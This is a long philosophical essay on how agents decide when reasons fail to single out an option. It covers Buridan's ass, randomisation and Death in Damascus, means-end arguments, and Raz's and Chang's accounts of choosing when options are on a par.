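Stone describes these situations as ones in which the reasons an agent knows of fail to single out an option. This description covers preferential gaps as well as ties, and picking looks much less attractive in gaps. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* discusses "hard cases", in which there are reasons for each option but weighing them against each other doesn't settle which to take. Picking arbitrarily seems wrong in such cases. Most explanations of this appeal to the options and how their values compare. The article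 proposes that an agent may have a *reason to choose*, as opposed to picking, and that this reason can lie in the choice itself and not in any of the options. For example, Sartre's student might wrong his mother by tossing a coin over whether to leave her, even if he stayed home as a result.

This plausibly explains why a coin toss would offend her, but it creates a problem for the student. If choosing requires a reason that favours one option, and he has none, then a reason to choose is a reason to do something he can't yet do.

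### When randomising has a point

Randomisation has very little role in standard decision theory. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) begins with a driver who approaches a stop sign at an empty junction. Stopping wastes time and petrol, but there is a small chance that a police officer is watching. If stopping is a loss of 1 and the risk of a fine is equivalent to a loss of 0.8, she should drive through. Tossing a coin to decide would give her an expected loss of 0.9, which is better than stopping but worse than driving through.

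As with the lotteries earlier, choosing at random between two options is never worth more than taking the better one. An agent who faces a tie may therefore toss a coin, but she may equally well take the left-hand option out of habit. Icard uses this argument to explain why decision theorists regard randomisation as marginal, even though engineers routinely improve algorithms by adding random noise.

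The argument assumes that the agent can assign probabilities to the relevant states of the world, and that those states don't depend causally on what she does. The second assumption fails if she plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who will learn her strategy before moving, and there she does better to be unpredictable. Leaving such cases aside, Icard finds two good reasons to randomise. The first is almost trivial: an agent may be unsure what to do, and the best-looking option she knows of may involve randomising. The second is that an agent with limited memory can do strictly better with a randomising device, even if she is ideally rational in every other way.

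A forgetful person looking for her keys illustrates the point about memory. The keys are equally likely to be in the left drawer or the right one. She has time for two attempts, but after each one she forgets which drawer she opened. If her rule is to open the left drawer, she opens it both times and has a one in two chance of finding the keys. If she picks a drawer at random on each attempt, she misses the keys only when she opens the wrong drawer twice, so her chance rises to three in four. With a working memory, she would open one drawer and then the other and always find them. Randomising helps because it sometimes leads her to open both drawers, which no fixed rule available to her can do. Tossing a coin once at the start, to decide which drawer to open both times, would not help.

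So "take the one on the left" is a good rule for breaking a tie between cans of soup but a bad one for drawers. In both cases the agent has no reason to prefer either side on any one occasion, but the forgetful searcher's selections have a cumulative effect.

### Ties that deliberation produces

The ties discussed so far existed before anyone thought about them, but deliberation can also create ties. Icard gives the example of a goalkeeper facing a penalty. The kicker has gone right three times, so the goalkeeper expects another shot to the right. But the kicker may foresee this and go left, and the goalkeeper may foresee that too. As soon as the goalkeeper starts to favour one side, that is a reason to think the kicker has anticipated it.

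Decision theorists study a purer case called *Death in Damascus*, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted which city he will be in and made an appointment there. He can stay or go to Aleppo, but nothing he does now will change where Death will be. Suppose that survival is worth 10 to him and death 0, that travelling to Aleppo reduces the value of either outcome by 1, and that Death's predictions are right 90 per cent of the time.

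*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would bring about, given how likely the agent thinks it is that the world is one way or another. The traveller can't influence Death's whereabouts, but his own intentions are evidence about them. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to his going to Aleppo. Death is waiting in Aleppo if he will go there and Death predicted it correctly, or if he will stay and Death got it wrong. The chance of this is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The expected values are then:

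- Aleppo: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8*p*) − 1 = 8 − 8*p*
- Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8*p*) = 1 + 8*p*

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Chance that Death is in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 6 | 3 |
| 0.4375 | 45% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 9 |

If the traveller starts undecided, with *p* at 0.5, Damascus looks better, so he leans towards staying and *p* falls. If it falls as far as 0.25, Aleppo looks better and *p* rises again. If he adjusts gradually, *p* settles at 0.4375, where both acts are worth 4.5.

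In the small-improvement test, slightly improving one option would settle an ordinary tie, but it does not settle this one. If the travel cost falls to 0.9, Aleppo is at first worth 4.6 and Damascus still 4.5. The traveller then leans a little more towards Aleppo, which makes it more likely that Death is there, and he becomes indifferent again at a *p* of about 0.444, with both acts worth 4.55. He ends up indifferent for any travel cost below 8. His indifference survives small improvements, as a preferential gap does, although he values the two acts exactly equally whenever he ends up indifferent.

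The philosopher James Joyce argues, in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012) and in a 2018 paper, that the traveller may then pick whether to go or stay. By this point the traveller has taken into account everything he can learn about where Death is by deliberating, and neither act looks better than the other.

The obvious objection is that the traveller's pick is unstable. When the shopper settles on the left-hand can, the right-hand can becomes no more attractive. But when the traveller settles on Aleppo and becomes sure that he will go, Aleppo is worth 0 to him and Damascus 9. If he settles on Damascus, it is worth 1 and Aleppo 8. He can be indifferent only while he does not know what he will do, and once he picks, he knows.

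Joyce accepts that the traveller will regret whatever he does, but denies that this makes his act irrational. The traveller need only act on a view of his options that reflects all the evidence available to him while he deliberates. If he reopens the question after picking Aleppo, he will end up back at 0.4375. And if we forbid acts that an agent foresees regretting, we forbid both going and staying. This reply is strong when picking and acting happen together, as when someone grabs a can, but weaker when time passes between them. On the long road to Aleppo, the traveller would have a fresh reason to turn back at every milestone. A deadline helps him, because if the only caravan leaves at dusk and he can't leave it once it has set off, he has to keep to his pick only until then.

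Joyce's traveller must also pick in a way that he cannot predict. The shopper can rely on a known habit. But suppose the traveller knows that he always breaks ties by staying where he is. Then he can foresee that he will stay, so *p* drops to 0. Aleppo is now worth 8 and staying is worth 1, so the options are no longer tied.

It also matters whether Death can predict how the traveller breaks the tie. Icard notes that both supporters and critics of causal decision theory have defended randomising in Death in Damascus. If the traveller tosses a fair coin whose outcome Death can't foresee, his average result is 4.5 wherever Death is waiting. He gets −1 or 10 if Death is in Aleppo, and 9 or 0 if Death is in Damascus. Travellers whose decisions Death predicts with 90 per cent accuracy do much worse, averaging 0 if they go and 1 if they stay. A rival theory, *evidential decision theory*, ranks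 acts by how good the news of performing them would be. It therefore ranks staying above going, so on this theory there was never a tie.

The result of a coin toss also gives the traveller no new evidence about where Death is, but he may still not want to act on it. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city and the coin comes up for Aleppo, going is worth 4 to him and staying is worth 5, because of the cost of the journey. He will be content to follow the coin whichever way it lands only if he thinks the chance that Death is in Aleppo is exactly 45 per cent.

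## The view that the goal of reaching a decision supplies the reason

The shopper has a reason to take one of the cans, and the donkey has a much stronger reason to take one of the bales. Some philosophers think neither needs any further reason. On their view, the donkey's need to settle on a bale in time gives it a reason to go to the left one, even though it would have had just as good a reason to go to the right one.

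### The argument from means and ends

The argument has four steps:

1. The donkey has a strong reason to eat from one bale or the other soon.
2. Going to the left bale is enough to achieve that, and nothing else the donkey could do would achieve it better.
3. Anyone with a reason to pursue an end has a reason to take any means that is enough to achieve it, as long as no better means is available.
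4. So the donkey has a reason to go to the left bale.

If hunger then leads the donkey to the left bale, it goes there for a reason. The same argument applies equally to the right bale, so the reason is not contrastive. It favours going left over starving, but not over going right.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose a driver on her way to hospital can cross the river by either of two equally quick bridges. If her passenger asks why she is crossing the north bridge, she can answer that she is going to the hospital. Someone might reject step 3 because they think a reason must favour an action over every alternative. They would then have to say that she has no reason to cross either bridge, although she has an excellent reason to get to the other side.

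In *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, Weintraub (2012) asks separately whether the donkey can choose a bale and whether it can do so rationally. She holds that an agent can choose when no option is better than the others, and that doing so without a sufficient reason can be perfectly reasonable.

Dellsén and Sharadin (2017) say in *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass* that philosophers generally agree it would be rational for the donkey to go to either bale, and they offer a short proof. The donkey must go left, go right or go to neither bale. Rationality can't require the impossible, so it can't forbid all three. It does forbid going to neither, because the donkey would starve, so it must permit going to at least one bale. Since nothing distinguishes the two, it presumably permits going to either. This shows that the donkey makes no mistake by going left, but not that it has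 a reason to go left, since rationality also permits things the donkey has no reason to do, such as twitching its ears on the way.

A deadline can't justify a belief in the same way. Suppose the donkey knows that one bale is bigger but has no idea which. It may go to the left bale, but however hungry it is, it shouldn't believe that the left bale is bigger. Dellsén and Sharadin point out that beliefs come in degrees, so the donkey can be 50 per cent confident in each possibility. But it has to go to one bale or the other to eat.

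### When not deciding is worse

In "Choice without Preference" (1960), a history and analysis of the problem, Nicholas Rescher considered al-Ghazali's man with the two dates. As *God's problem of multiple choice* reports, Rescher gave the man three options: take neither date, use a procedure that favours one of them, or select one at random. Only the second and third get him a date, so he should reject the first.

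*God's problem of multiple choice* gives a different argument for the same conclusion. Someone who doesn't care for dates can reasonably ignore both. But once he has decided not to go without one, he has a good reason not to remain undecided between the two, because he would then end up with neither.

The article objects to Rescher that deciding doesn't always bring a reward. In its counterexample, a psychopath asks his victim whether to shoot him through the left temple or the right, and won't shoot until the victim answers. If being shot is worth −10 either way and keeping quiet is worth 0, the victim has no reason to settle the question. Step 1 fails, and the rest of the argument fails with it. So an agent's goal of deciding usually depends on its wanting what the decision will bring, just as the donkey needs to decide because it needs to eat.

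Rescher also held that random selection is the only reasonable way to settle a tie. The rewards he listed don't support this, because a procedure that favours the left date gets the man a date too. Rescher thought the man would be irrational to use such a procedure. That seems right if the man has talked himself into believing that the left date is sweeter, but it seems wrong if he knows the dates are equally good and takes the left one to save time. Rescher did allow people to take whichever option comes first, because he thought the order was random anyway. But, as *God's problem of multiple choice* notes, they must still select "first" over "last", which is the same difficulty as assigning the faces of a coin to the options.

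There may be a better argument for randomising. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that people regret a bad outcome less when a coin picked it, because they feel less responsible. One of his examples is a diner who remembers that she liked only one of two restaurants. The better one is worth 10 to her and the other 5, and she is 51 per cent confident that it is A. The average values are:

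- Going to A: 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 5 = 7.55
- Going to B: 0.49 × 10 + 0.51 × 5 = 7.45
- Tossing a coin: 7.5

Tossing a coin leaves her 0.05 worse off on average than going to A. If it reduces her expected regret by more than that, she should toss the coin even though A is slightly more promising. At 50 per cent confidence, the coin leaves her no worse off on average, so any reduction in regret would make it the best method. But a diner who never dwells on her mistakes gains nothing from the coin, and one who would regret leaving dinner to chance might be worse off. The prospect of less regret may give her a reason to decide by coin, but it gives her no reason to favour A over B before the coin lands.

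### What the donkey loses by waiting

Suppose that each bale is worth 10 to the donkey and that each minute of delay reduces that value by 1. Taking either bale now is worth 10, taking one after a minute is worth 9, and taking one after ten minutes is worth nothing.

In a near-tie, the donkey might gain something by looking further. Suppose one bale is worth 10.2 and the other 9.8, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If the donkey goes to one of them now, it gets 10 on average. If it spends a minute finding out which is better, it is sure to get the 10.2 but loses 1 for the delay, which leaves 9.2.

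| What the donkey does | Average result in a tie | Average result in the near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Takes either bale now | 10 | 10 |
| Waits a minute without learning anything | 9 | 9 |
| Spends a minute finding out which is better | 9 | 9.2 |

Finding out which bale is better gains the donkey only 0.2 on average, half the difference between the bales, because half the time it would have gone to the better bale anyway. A one-minute inspection loses the donkey 1, so it is worthwhile only if the bales differ by more than 2. With a difference of 0.4, an inspection is worthwhile only if it takes less than 12 seconds.

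The philosopher Otto Neurath made a similar point in a 1913 paper. *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass* (Stoeltzner, 2001) explains that Neurath saw such situations in both science and society. He argued that when several courses of action are equally rational, looking for a reason to prefer one wastes resources. He thought a rationalist should admit this and let an "auxiliary motive", ultimately a coin toss, decide. Neurath called the refusal to admit it pseudorationalism.

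A near-tie may also give the donkey a weak contrastive reason, like the tenant's hunch about the two flats. If the left bale seems slightly more likely to be the better one, that likelihood and the need to eat are both reasons for the donkey to go left at once. The goal of deciding has to supply the whole reason only when the donkey has no such leaning.

The form of the deadline also matters. Suppose waiting does the donkey no harm for an hour, after which it collapses. It then has a reason to eat within the hour, but no reason to set off after three minutes rather than forty, so it faces a second tie, over when to go. In practice, even a small risk will usually break this tie. If there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that another animal will eat all the hay, the donkey loses 0.1 on average by waiting a minute, so it should go now.

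The donkey could also be undecided between looking further and going. In the near-tie, an inspection that takes exactly 12 seconds loses as much through delay as it gains. But the donkey gets hungrier as it waits, so each further look loses more. If a second look would lose 0.3 and could still gain only 0.2, the donkey should look at most once. The theory of optimal stopping covers longer searches.

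### Whether the agent intends to take that option

If the donkey goes left for a reason, it seems to follow that it goes left intentionally. This is a problem for Donald Davidson's theory that to intend an action is to reach an overall judgement that it is desirable. Ulatowski (2021), in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan’s Ass*, illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone can stop at bookshop A or bookshop B, but not both, and finds them equally attractive.

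Davidson's judgement must compare the action with its alternatives, and it could do so in two ways. It could be the judgement that going to A is at least as desirable as anything else she could do. She would judge the same of going to B, so she would intend to go to A and also intend to go to B. But if it is rational to intend each of two things, it should be rational to intend both together, and she knows that she can't visit both shops. Or it could be the judgement that going to A is strictly more desirable. Then she could not intend to go to A while she still finds the shops equally attractive, yet people decide such things all the time without changing their view of the shops. A defender of Davidson could say that she comes to think A better in the course of deciding, but then she would have changed her mind about the shops without learning anything about either.

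Bratman avoids the problem by separating intentions from judgements of value. On his theory, intentions are parts of plans, and they control action, whereas desires only influence it. A person can form an intention to go to A without thinking A is better, and then build other plans around going there, such as meeting a friend nearby.

Ulatowski thinks this avoids the problem without solving it, because Bratman hasn't shown why A is the right shop to settle on. In his example, Colleen knows that her local shop usually has two rows of Pepsi bottles in the fridge. She plans to take a bottle from the left row but arrives to find three rows, which her plan didn't allow for. Ulatowski says that if she can simply drop the plan and make another on the spot, she had no use for it.

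Neither point seems decisive. Asking why A is the right shop means asking for a contrastive reason, and defenders of the means-end argument deny that she needs one. The third row doesn't undermine Colleen's plan to buy a Pepsi. Her plan to use the left row was useless from the start because nothing else depended on it, whereas the other woman's friend is waiting near shop A. Ulatowski himself suggests that distinguishing general from specific intentions might help.

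Dellsén and Sharadin develop a version of this idea in which intentions have strengths. They argue that the donkey should have a very strong intention to go to one bale or the other, and equally strong intentions to go left and to go right. They defend the equal strengths by considering what would happen if the donkey found one more straw in the right bale. If, for example, it had arbitrarily intended to go left with strength 0.6 and right with strength 0.4, and the extra straw raised the intention to go right by 0.1, it would still intend more strongly to go left, even though it wants as much hay as possible and now knows that the right bale has more. If the intentions had started out equal, any improvement to one bale would have made the intention to go to that bale the stronger one.

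But if the intentions are equal, it is hard to see how the donkey can go left intentionally. Dellsén and Sharadin answer that people don't always do what they most strongly intend. Someone may intend to finish her book more strongly than she intends to watch television, and still watch television intentionally. What she does depends on her motivation at the time, which may not match her intentions. This answer explains how the donkey can act only by assuming that its motivation to go left was stronger at that moment, which its need to eat soon can't explain.

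Eugene Chislenko proposes a different solution in *A Solution for Buridan's Ass* (2016). As Shao describes it, an agent in a tie can "act nonintentionally" to select an option. The shopper would intend to take a can and let her hand land on one, without ever intending to take the left one. If this is right, step 4 of the means-end argument may be too strong, because her reason would apply to taking a can but not to taking that particular one. The idea fits a quick grab from a shelf very well but fits the bookshops less well, since someone who has told a friend to meet her near A surely intends to go to A. Perhaps her thoughts just settled on A, and she formed the intention afterwards.

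### Acting now and going left

Suppose the donkey also assigns a value of 5 to having made a decision, whichever bale it chooses. Going left is now worth 15, going right is worth 15, and waiting another minute is still worth 9. However much the donkey values deciding, the same amount is added to both bales, which makes waiting worse by comparison but doesn't break the tie. So the goal of deciding can explain why the donkey acts now, but not why it goes left.

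People disagree about whether a choice requires the second explanation. The case for requiring it is strongest when other people have a stake in the outcome. Suppose the hospital administrator gives the kidney to Ana and not to Ben, who had an equal claim. If Ben asks why, the administrator can say that somebody had to receive the kidney before it became unusable. That fully explains why she gave it away that night. But, like the shopper's answer about her can, it doesn't explain why Ana got it rather than Ben. If the administrator had no better answer, it would be misleading to tell Ben that she chose Ana over him.

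Rescher seems to have taken this side. *Decision-Time for the Donkey* (2013), a blog post about the 1969 version of his essay, quotes him as saying that when a coin decides, we have made a choice "purely by courtesy", and that selection would be the more correct term. The post objects that "choice" can properly refer to any selection, and that Rescher was thinking only of selections made with some care.

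The case against requiring a contrastive reason is that nobody's reasons settle every detail of what they do. Someone who accepts a job after weeks of thought has to send her acceptance at some particular minute, but she has no reason to send it at 9.04 rather than 9.05. If choosing an action requires a reason to prefer it to every alternative, she did not choose to send the email at 9.04, and hardly anyone has ever chosen a fully specific action. Yet she sent it deliberately, knew what she was doing and could have stopped, which is what we usually want to know when we ask whether somebody had a choice.

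This second argument shows that she can act for a reason that doesn't settle every detail, but it doesn't show that she chose the details. It seems natural to say that she chose to accept the job and picked the minute, and that the donkey chose hay over starvation and picked the left bale. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser could agree, since they accept that people can choose to pick. The means-end view therefore differs from theirs less than it first appears to. It explains well why going left is sensible for the donkey, but it doesn't make the pick between bales a choice in their sense.

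The view has more trouble with preferential gaps. Suppose Sartre's student must give the Free French an answer by morning. Either answer would meet the deadline, so by the means-end argument he has equally good reasons to say yes and to say no. Those reasons are real, but they have nothing to do with whether he should leave his mother, which is the question he is agonising about. He could meet the deadline without considering her at all.

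### Whether a habit is enough

In the example so far, the donkey goes left because it needs to eat soon, but an animal might simply tend to turn left whenever two attractions are equally strong. Champagne remarks that rational animals would be at a severe disadvantage if they had not evolved ways out of paralysis. Such a tendency would help an animal decide in time even if it did not have that goal.

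One way to tell the two apart is to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose one bale is mouldy and worth nothing, and the other is worth 10. The donkey can't tell which is which, but it knows from experience that the farmer will remove the mouldy one in two minutes. If it goes to either bale now, it gets 5 on average. If it waits, it gets 8, after subtracting 2 for the delay. A donkey that goes left in order to eat well and soon will wait this time, while one that turns left automatically whenever it can't tell the bales apart will go now.

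The benefits of deciding quickly may explain why the second donkey has its tendency, since ancestors that hesitated would have been more likely to starve. But those benefits are not the donkey's own reason for going left, just as the benefits of blinking are not a person's reason for blinking.

Someone who acts from habit can still have the goal of reaching a decision. The shopper took up her habit of reaching for the left-hand can to avoid dithering, and she would drop it if the left-hand cans were often dented. She needn't think about any of this while shopping, as long as she would notice if the habit stopped serving her and change it. She also doesn't need to think separately about the importance of deciding. Wanting soup and being short of time are enough, though someone who catches herself dithering may also resolve to make up her mind before the bus comes.

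### Whether a default rule is a hidden preference

Some people object that saving the donkey with a rule such as "go left when stuck" is cheating. In the strictest version of the story, the donkey responds only to the size and distance of the bales. A rule that sends it left is an inclination that the story excludes, so a donkey with that rule was never evenly balanced. On this view, tossing a coin doesn't help either. How the coin lands also has causes, so a donkey that will obey the coin is already inclined towards whichever bale the coin will indicate. It appears balanced only because nobody knows yet which bale that is.

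One reply is that the strict version describes a very odd animal, which will die if it thinks for too long but ignores that danger when deciding whether to keep thinking. A donkey that considered the danger would see a third option besides left and right, which is to keep looking for a better way to decide. That option loses value every minute. Once it is worth less than going to a bale, the donkey can use any easy rule, such as going right if it is right-hoofed. The objection is correct about an animal with only one rule for moving, but we learn little from it about an animal that can also notice it isn't making progress.

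Another reply is that the small-improvement test can distinguish a bias from a default rule. Suppose the donkey values each bale at 10 and being on the left at 0.5. If someone adds clover worth 0.1 to the right bale, the donkey still goes left, because 10.5 is more than 10.1, and so it gives up some food to be on the left. A donkey that values the bales equally and has a rule for ties will go right as soon as the clover is added, so it gives up no food by having the rule.

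As Danan's example of the two goods showed, the test can't exclude a preference for the left so faint that any amount of clover outweighs it. But a preference for which the donkey wouldn't give up a single mouthful looks more like another name for the rule than a reason to go left. The objection is right that something inclines the donkey to the left, but the donkey can still value the bales equally.

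The rule needs a condition, because a donkey that always goes left will sometimes go where there is no hay. It should go left only when the bales are equal or when finding out which is better would take too much time or effort. Recognising in time that either is the case may itself be difficult.

A default that does the agent no harm can also be very unfair to others. Suppose employers settle every tie between two applicants by taking the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. The employers lose nothing, since the applicants are equally good. But if Adams and Young tie for 20 jobs, Adams gets all 20. If the employers flipped a coin each time, each applicant would get 10 on average. Young could reasonably call the rule biased, even though none of the employers preferred Adams.

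## The view that an agent can choose by committing itself

Sartre's student can give the Free French an answer by morning without settling whether he ought to leave his mother. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang accept that someone in his position has no reasons left that favour one side, but both think he can still choose. Raz holds that the will selects from the options that reasons leave open, while Chang holds that the student can give himself a new reason by committing to one of them.

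### Reasons that narrow the options

In *Incommensurability and agency*, Raz compares two pictures of human action. On the *rationalist* picture, people normally do what they think they have the strongest reason to do. On the *classical* picture, which Raz prefers, a person's reasons normally rule out some options and leave several others *eligible*, and she then takes one of these. An option is eligible if she could take it without going against her reasons.

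Times Higher Education's *Charity or char*, a review of Raz, describes someone who has had a modest pay rise and could either give more to charity or hire a cleaner. She has clear reasons for both, but they are so different that she can't rank one above the other, and it seems wrong to call them equal. She can conclude from her reasons that both options are eligible, and after that she simply has to decide.

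Bridges (2023) explains in *Beyond 'Rationalism'* why a rationalist finds this baffling. If the agent's reasons can't explain why she hired the cleaner rather than giving the money away, her own action should be a mystery to her. Raz answers that she did hire the cleaner for a reason, such as having more free time, and that nothing defeated that reason, but it isn't the full explanation. The rest may be a want that her reasons allow but don't require.

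Bridges agrees with Raz that reasons rarely single out one option, but denies that this leaves the explanation incomplete. If a woman says she drove downtown to get a haircut, that may be all anyone wants to know. Someone could still ask why she didn't take the train, and she may or may not have an answer. An explanation fills a particular gap in somebody's understanding, and no explanation fills every gap. This is convincing about cars and trains but less convincing about the student, because his mother will ask, "why them and not me?"

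Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, also criticizes Raz's appeal to wants. Raz imagines someone who can't compare a pear with a banana but wants the pear, and says that wanting it makes it rational to take it. Chang replies that if the want counts, it should have counted from the start, which would have made the pear the better option. On her view, if the want doesn't count, bringing it in later changes the question. But Raz may need the want only to explain why the person took the pear, since taking it is already reasonable if both fruits are eligible.

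### Options on a par

Chang begins her own account with a diner who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet, so by the small-improvement test the two weren't equally tasty. The epistemicist claim that she just can't tell how the options compare is harder to make here, because people are normally the authority on what tastes better to them right now.

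Chang concludes that two things can compare in ways other than better, worse and equal. She asks whether the difference in value between them favours one side, and whether it has any size.

| Comparison | Does the difference favour one side? | Is it greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorbet and a saucer of mud (better) | Yes | Yes |
| Sorbet and the same sorbet (equal) | No | No |
| Sorbet and apple pie (on a par) | No | Yes |

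Options are typically on a par when they are good in very different ways but roughly as good as each other overall. Unlike equality, parity isn't transitive. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie.

Chang agrees with Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser that a rational agent picks between equal options. When options are on a par, she thinks the agent can commit to one. She distinguishes *given* reasons, which come from facts or desires, from *will-based* reasons, which an agent creates for taking an option by committing to some feature of it. Suppose careers in law and philosophy are on a par for someone. If she commits to the financial security of law, she has a further reason to become a lawyer, and law may now be what she has most reason to do overall. Someone else in her position could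 commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and neither would be making a mistake.

She could also *drift* into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents, without putting herself behind either consideration. Chang regards drifting as intentional and rational, and says that law schools are full of people who drifted into law.

Raz and Chang therefore give different reasons for calling the student's selection a choice. On Raz's account, the student joins the Free French for a good reason and by an exercise of his own will, although he had an undefeated reason to stay at home. On Chang's account, once he has committed to the fight, he has a contrastive reason to join, so he chooses even in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's strict sense.

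### Rankings that an agent may adopt

*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) offers a model that can describe such cases without will-based reasons. The model uses all the *permissible* preference rankings, meaning those it would not be unfitting to have. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher, and two options are equal if every permissible ranking puts them level. If permissible rankings disagree, the options are incommensurable. The student may reasonably put either the fight or his mother first, so his options are incommensurable.

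The model also allows for degrees. Hájek and Rabinowicz ask whether Einstein was more of a genius than Bach, then replace Bach with Chopin, Schumann and finally Salieri. Each replacement makes it easier to favour Einstein, and with Salieri there is no doubt. They suggest measuring the degree by the proportion of permissible rankings that put one option higher.

The law and teaching jobs from earlier can illustrate the measure. Law scored 8 for income and 4 for usefulness, teaching scored 4 and 8, and either consideration could count up to twice as heavily as the other. So income can have any share of the total weight from a third to two thirds. If law's income score rises by *r*, law comes out ahead whenever income's share is greater than 4 ÷ (8 + *r*). Counting all the permissible shares evenly gives these proportions:

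| Rise in law's income score | Permissible weightings that favour law |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4.1 | 100% |

After a rise of 3 points, law is close to what Hájek and Rabinowicz call *almost better*. She will probably lean towards it with some hesitation, but she may still prefer teaching.

On this model, the student could settle his question by adopting one of the rankings he was already permitted to hold, such as the one that puts the fight first. Wang (2024), in *An internalist approach to hard choices*, reaches a related view by assuming that people's reasons depend on their desires. On that assumption, deliberation can give the student more reason to fight only by making him want to fight more.

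People can't always bring about such a change when they want to. Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* gives the example of someone who dwells on the methods of industrial farming, hoping to strengthen a desire to eat vegan food. This may work, or it may just harden him to the cruelty. If reasons depend on desires in this way, the student can try to make up his mind but can't do it simply by deciding to.

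### When tossing a coin seems wrong

Tossing a coin seems fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona but wrong for Sartre's student, although both cases are gaps. According to Wang, Chang would find a coin toss at least slightly wrong for the holiday too. Wang disagrees, and most travellers probably would as well.

The kind of tie doesn't explain why the coin is acceptable for the holiday. Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, argues that someone who can't identify a best option because her preferences are incomplete faces a hard choice, meaning one she can't make with a rational justification. But the holiday may be a hard choice in this sense too. High stakes alone don't explain the difference either. When two patients have equal claims to a kidney, a lottery still seems the right way to decide, even though a life may depend on the outcome.

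| | Little at stake | A great deal at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Identical soup cans: a coin is fine | Two equal claims to a kidney: a coin is fine |
| Gap | Lisbon or Barcelona: a coin is fine | Sartre's student: a coin seems wrong |

Some cases don't fit the table's suggestion that a coin is wrong only when a gap and high stakes occur together. Suppose a son is deciding whether to read a solemn poem or a funny one at his father's funeral. Little depends on it, yet tossing a coin would seem cold. Now suppose one kidney patient is much younger and the other has small children. The administrator may well face a gap with a life at stake, but many people would consider a lottery fair. Participants in the kidney survey described earlier often asked for a coin flip even though the patients differed.

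A better explanation may be what tossing the coin would express. The son owes his father some thought about which poem suits him, and the student owes his mother some thought about what leaving would mean for her. The administrator owes both patients impartiality, which a coin expresses well, and the holidaymaker owes nobody anything. *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018), a blog post, takes a similar approach when it applies Chang's view to hard choices in medicine. It argues that by committing ourselves we acknowledge that values such as relieving suffering and supporting life are special.

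Chang tolerates drifting, which fits awkwardly with this. If the student may stay at home because that is easiest, it is hard to see why he may not toss a coin. Either way he takes no stand on what matters more to him, and his mother could complain about both.

### Whether anyone can create a reason at will

The main objection to Chang is that people can't give themselves reasons just by making up their minds, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*. Broome (2001) raises this objection in *Are intentions reasons?* against the view that intentions are reasons. Suppose a patient has reasons worth 10 to take her medicine and reasons worth 9 to skip it. If deciding to skip it gave her another reason worth 2, she could make skipping it right simply by deciding to.

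Chang's account doesn't allow this, because will-based reasons can determine what we have most reason to do only when given reasons are on a par. The patient's given reasons favour the medicine, so committing herself to refusing it wouldn't give her most reason to refuse. Nor can anyone create a good reason to commit murder. Elson compares given reasons to the fences of a playground within which we are free to create other reasons.

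Elson points out that this helps only if the worry was about creating bad reasons. Someone may doubt that we can create any reasons in this way, even harmless ones. If I promise you £10, I have a reason to pay you because there is now a promise, which is a new fact. A commitment in Chang's sense needs no such change outside the agent. Chang compares it to stipulating what a word will mean, which we also do by an act of will and which makes sense only if it can succeed. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because casting a spell also makes sense only if it can succeed, and spells don't work.

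Chang's objection to Raz about the pear can also be raised against her own account. Financial security was already one of the given reasons for becoming a lawyer, so committing to it seems to count it twice. She answers that the same fact can be two reasons if one has its source in the facts and the other in the will. This answer makes her account consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept that the will can be a source of reasons.

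Broome has a more modest explanation of what deciding does. He thinks an intention gives the agent no new reason, but that rationality requires her intentions to fit together. If the student intends to leave at dawn, he shouldn't also plan to have lunch with his mother that day. He can drop the intention to leave, but he can't sensibly keep both. This explains why a decision guides what people do next, without implying that the student now has more reason to join the fight than he did the night before.

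Even if commitments create reasons, we can ask why the student committed to the fight and not to his mother. He can't cite the will-based reason, since it didn't exist until he committed, and his given reasons favoured neither side. So he seems to have picked a commitment and then chosen in line with it, much as a shopper who tosses a coin must first pick which can gets heads. Chang can reply that the cases differ greatly, because the student makes himself into a particular kind of person by committing and the shopper does not. This seems right, and the difference is a good reason to call the commitment his own, but it doesn't give him a reason to commit to the fight rather than to his mother.

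Chang also argues from the way people deliberate. They often keep deliberating after concluding that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal, and this seems sensible. She suggests that they are creating reasons, since there are no more given reasons to find. Elson replies that people also keep deliberating when they think they know which option is best. He once kept searching after finding what looked like the best travel insurance policy, then bought that policy with more confidence that he wasn't wasting money. He adds that nobody should agonise over whether to choose a riper bunch of bananas or a bigger one, even if the two are incommensurable.

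Elson prefers to treat gaps as vagueness, so that it is neither true nor false that one option is better. He imagines having to find the shortest tall man in a crowded room, with every extra millimetre of height costing £1. Most people would look for a while and then pick a borderline case arbitrarily, which they could have done at the start. They hesitate because they are puzzled, and they don't create any reasons.

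### Identical cans and short deadlines

On Chang's account, the soup shopper has nothing to commit to. To commit to the left-hand can, she would have to put herself behind some feature that the other can lacks, and the only such feature is its position, which she doesn't care about. The model of permissible rankings leads to the same result. If the cans are equal, every permissible ranking ranks them equally, so none that she could adopt puts the left-hand can first.

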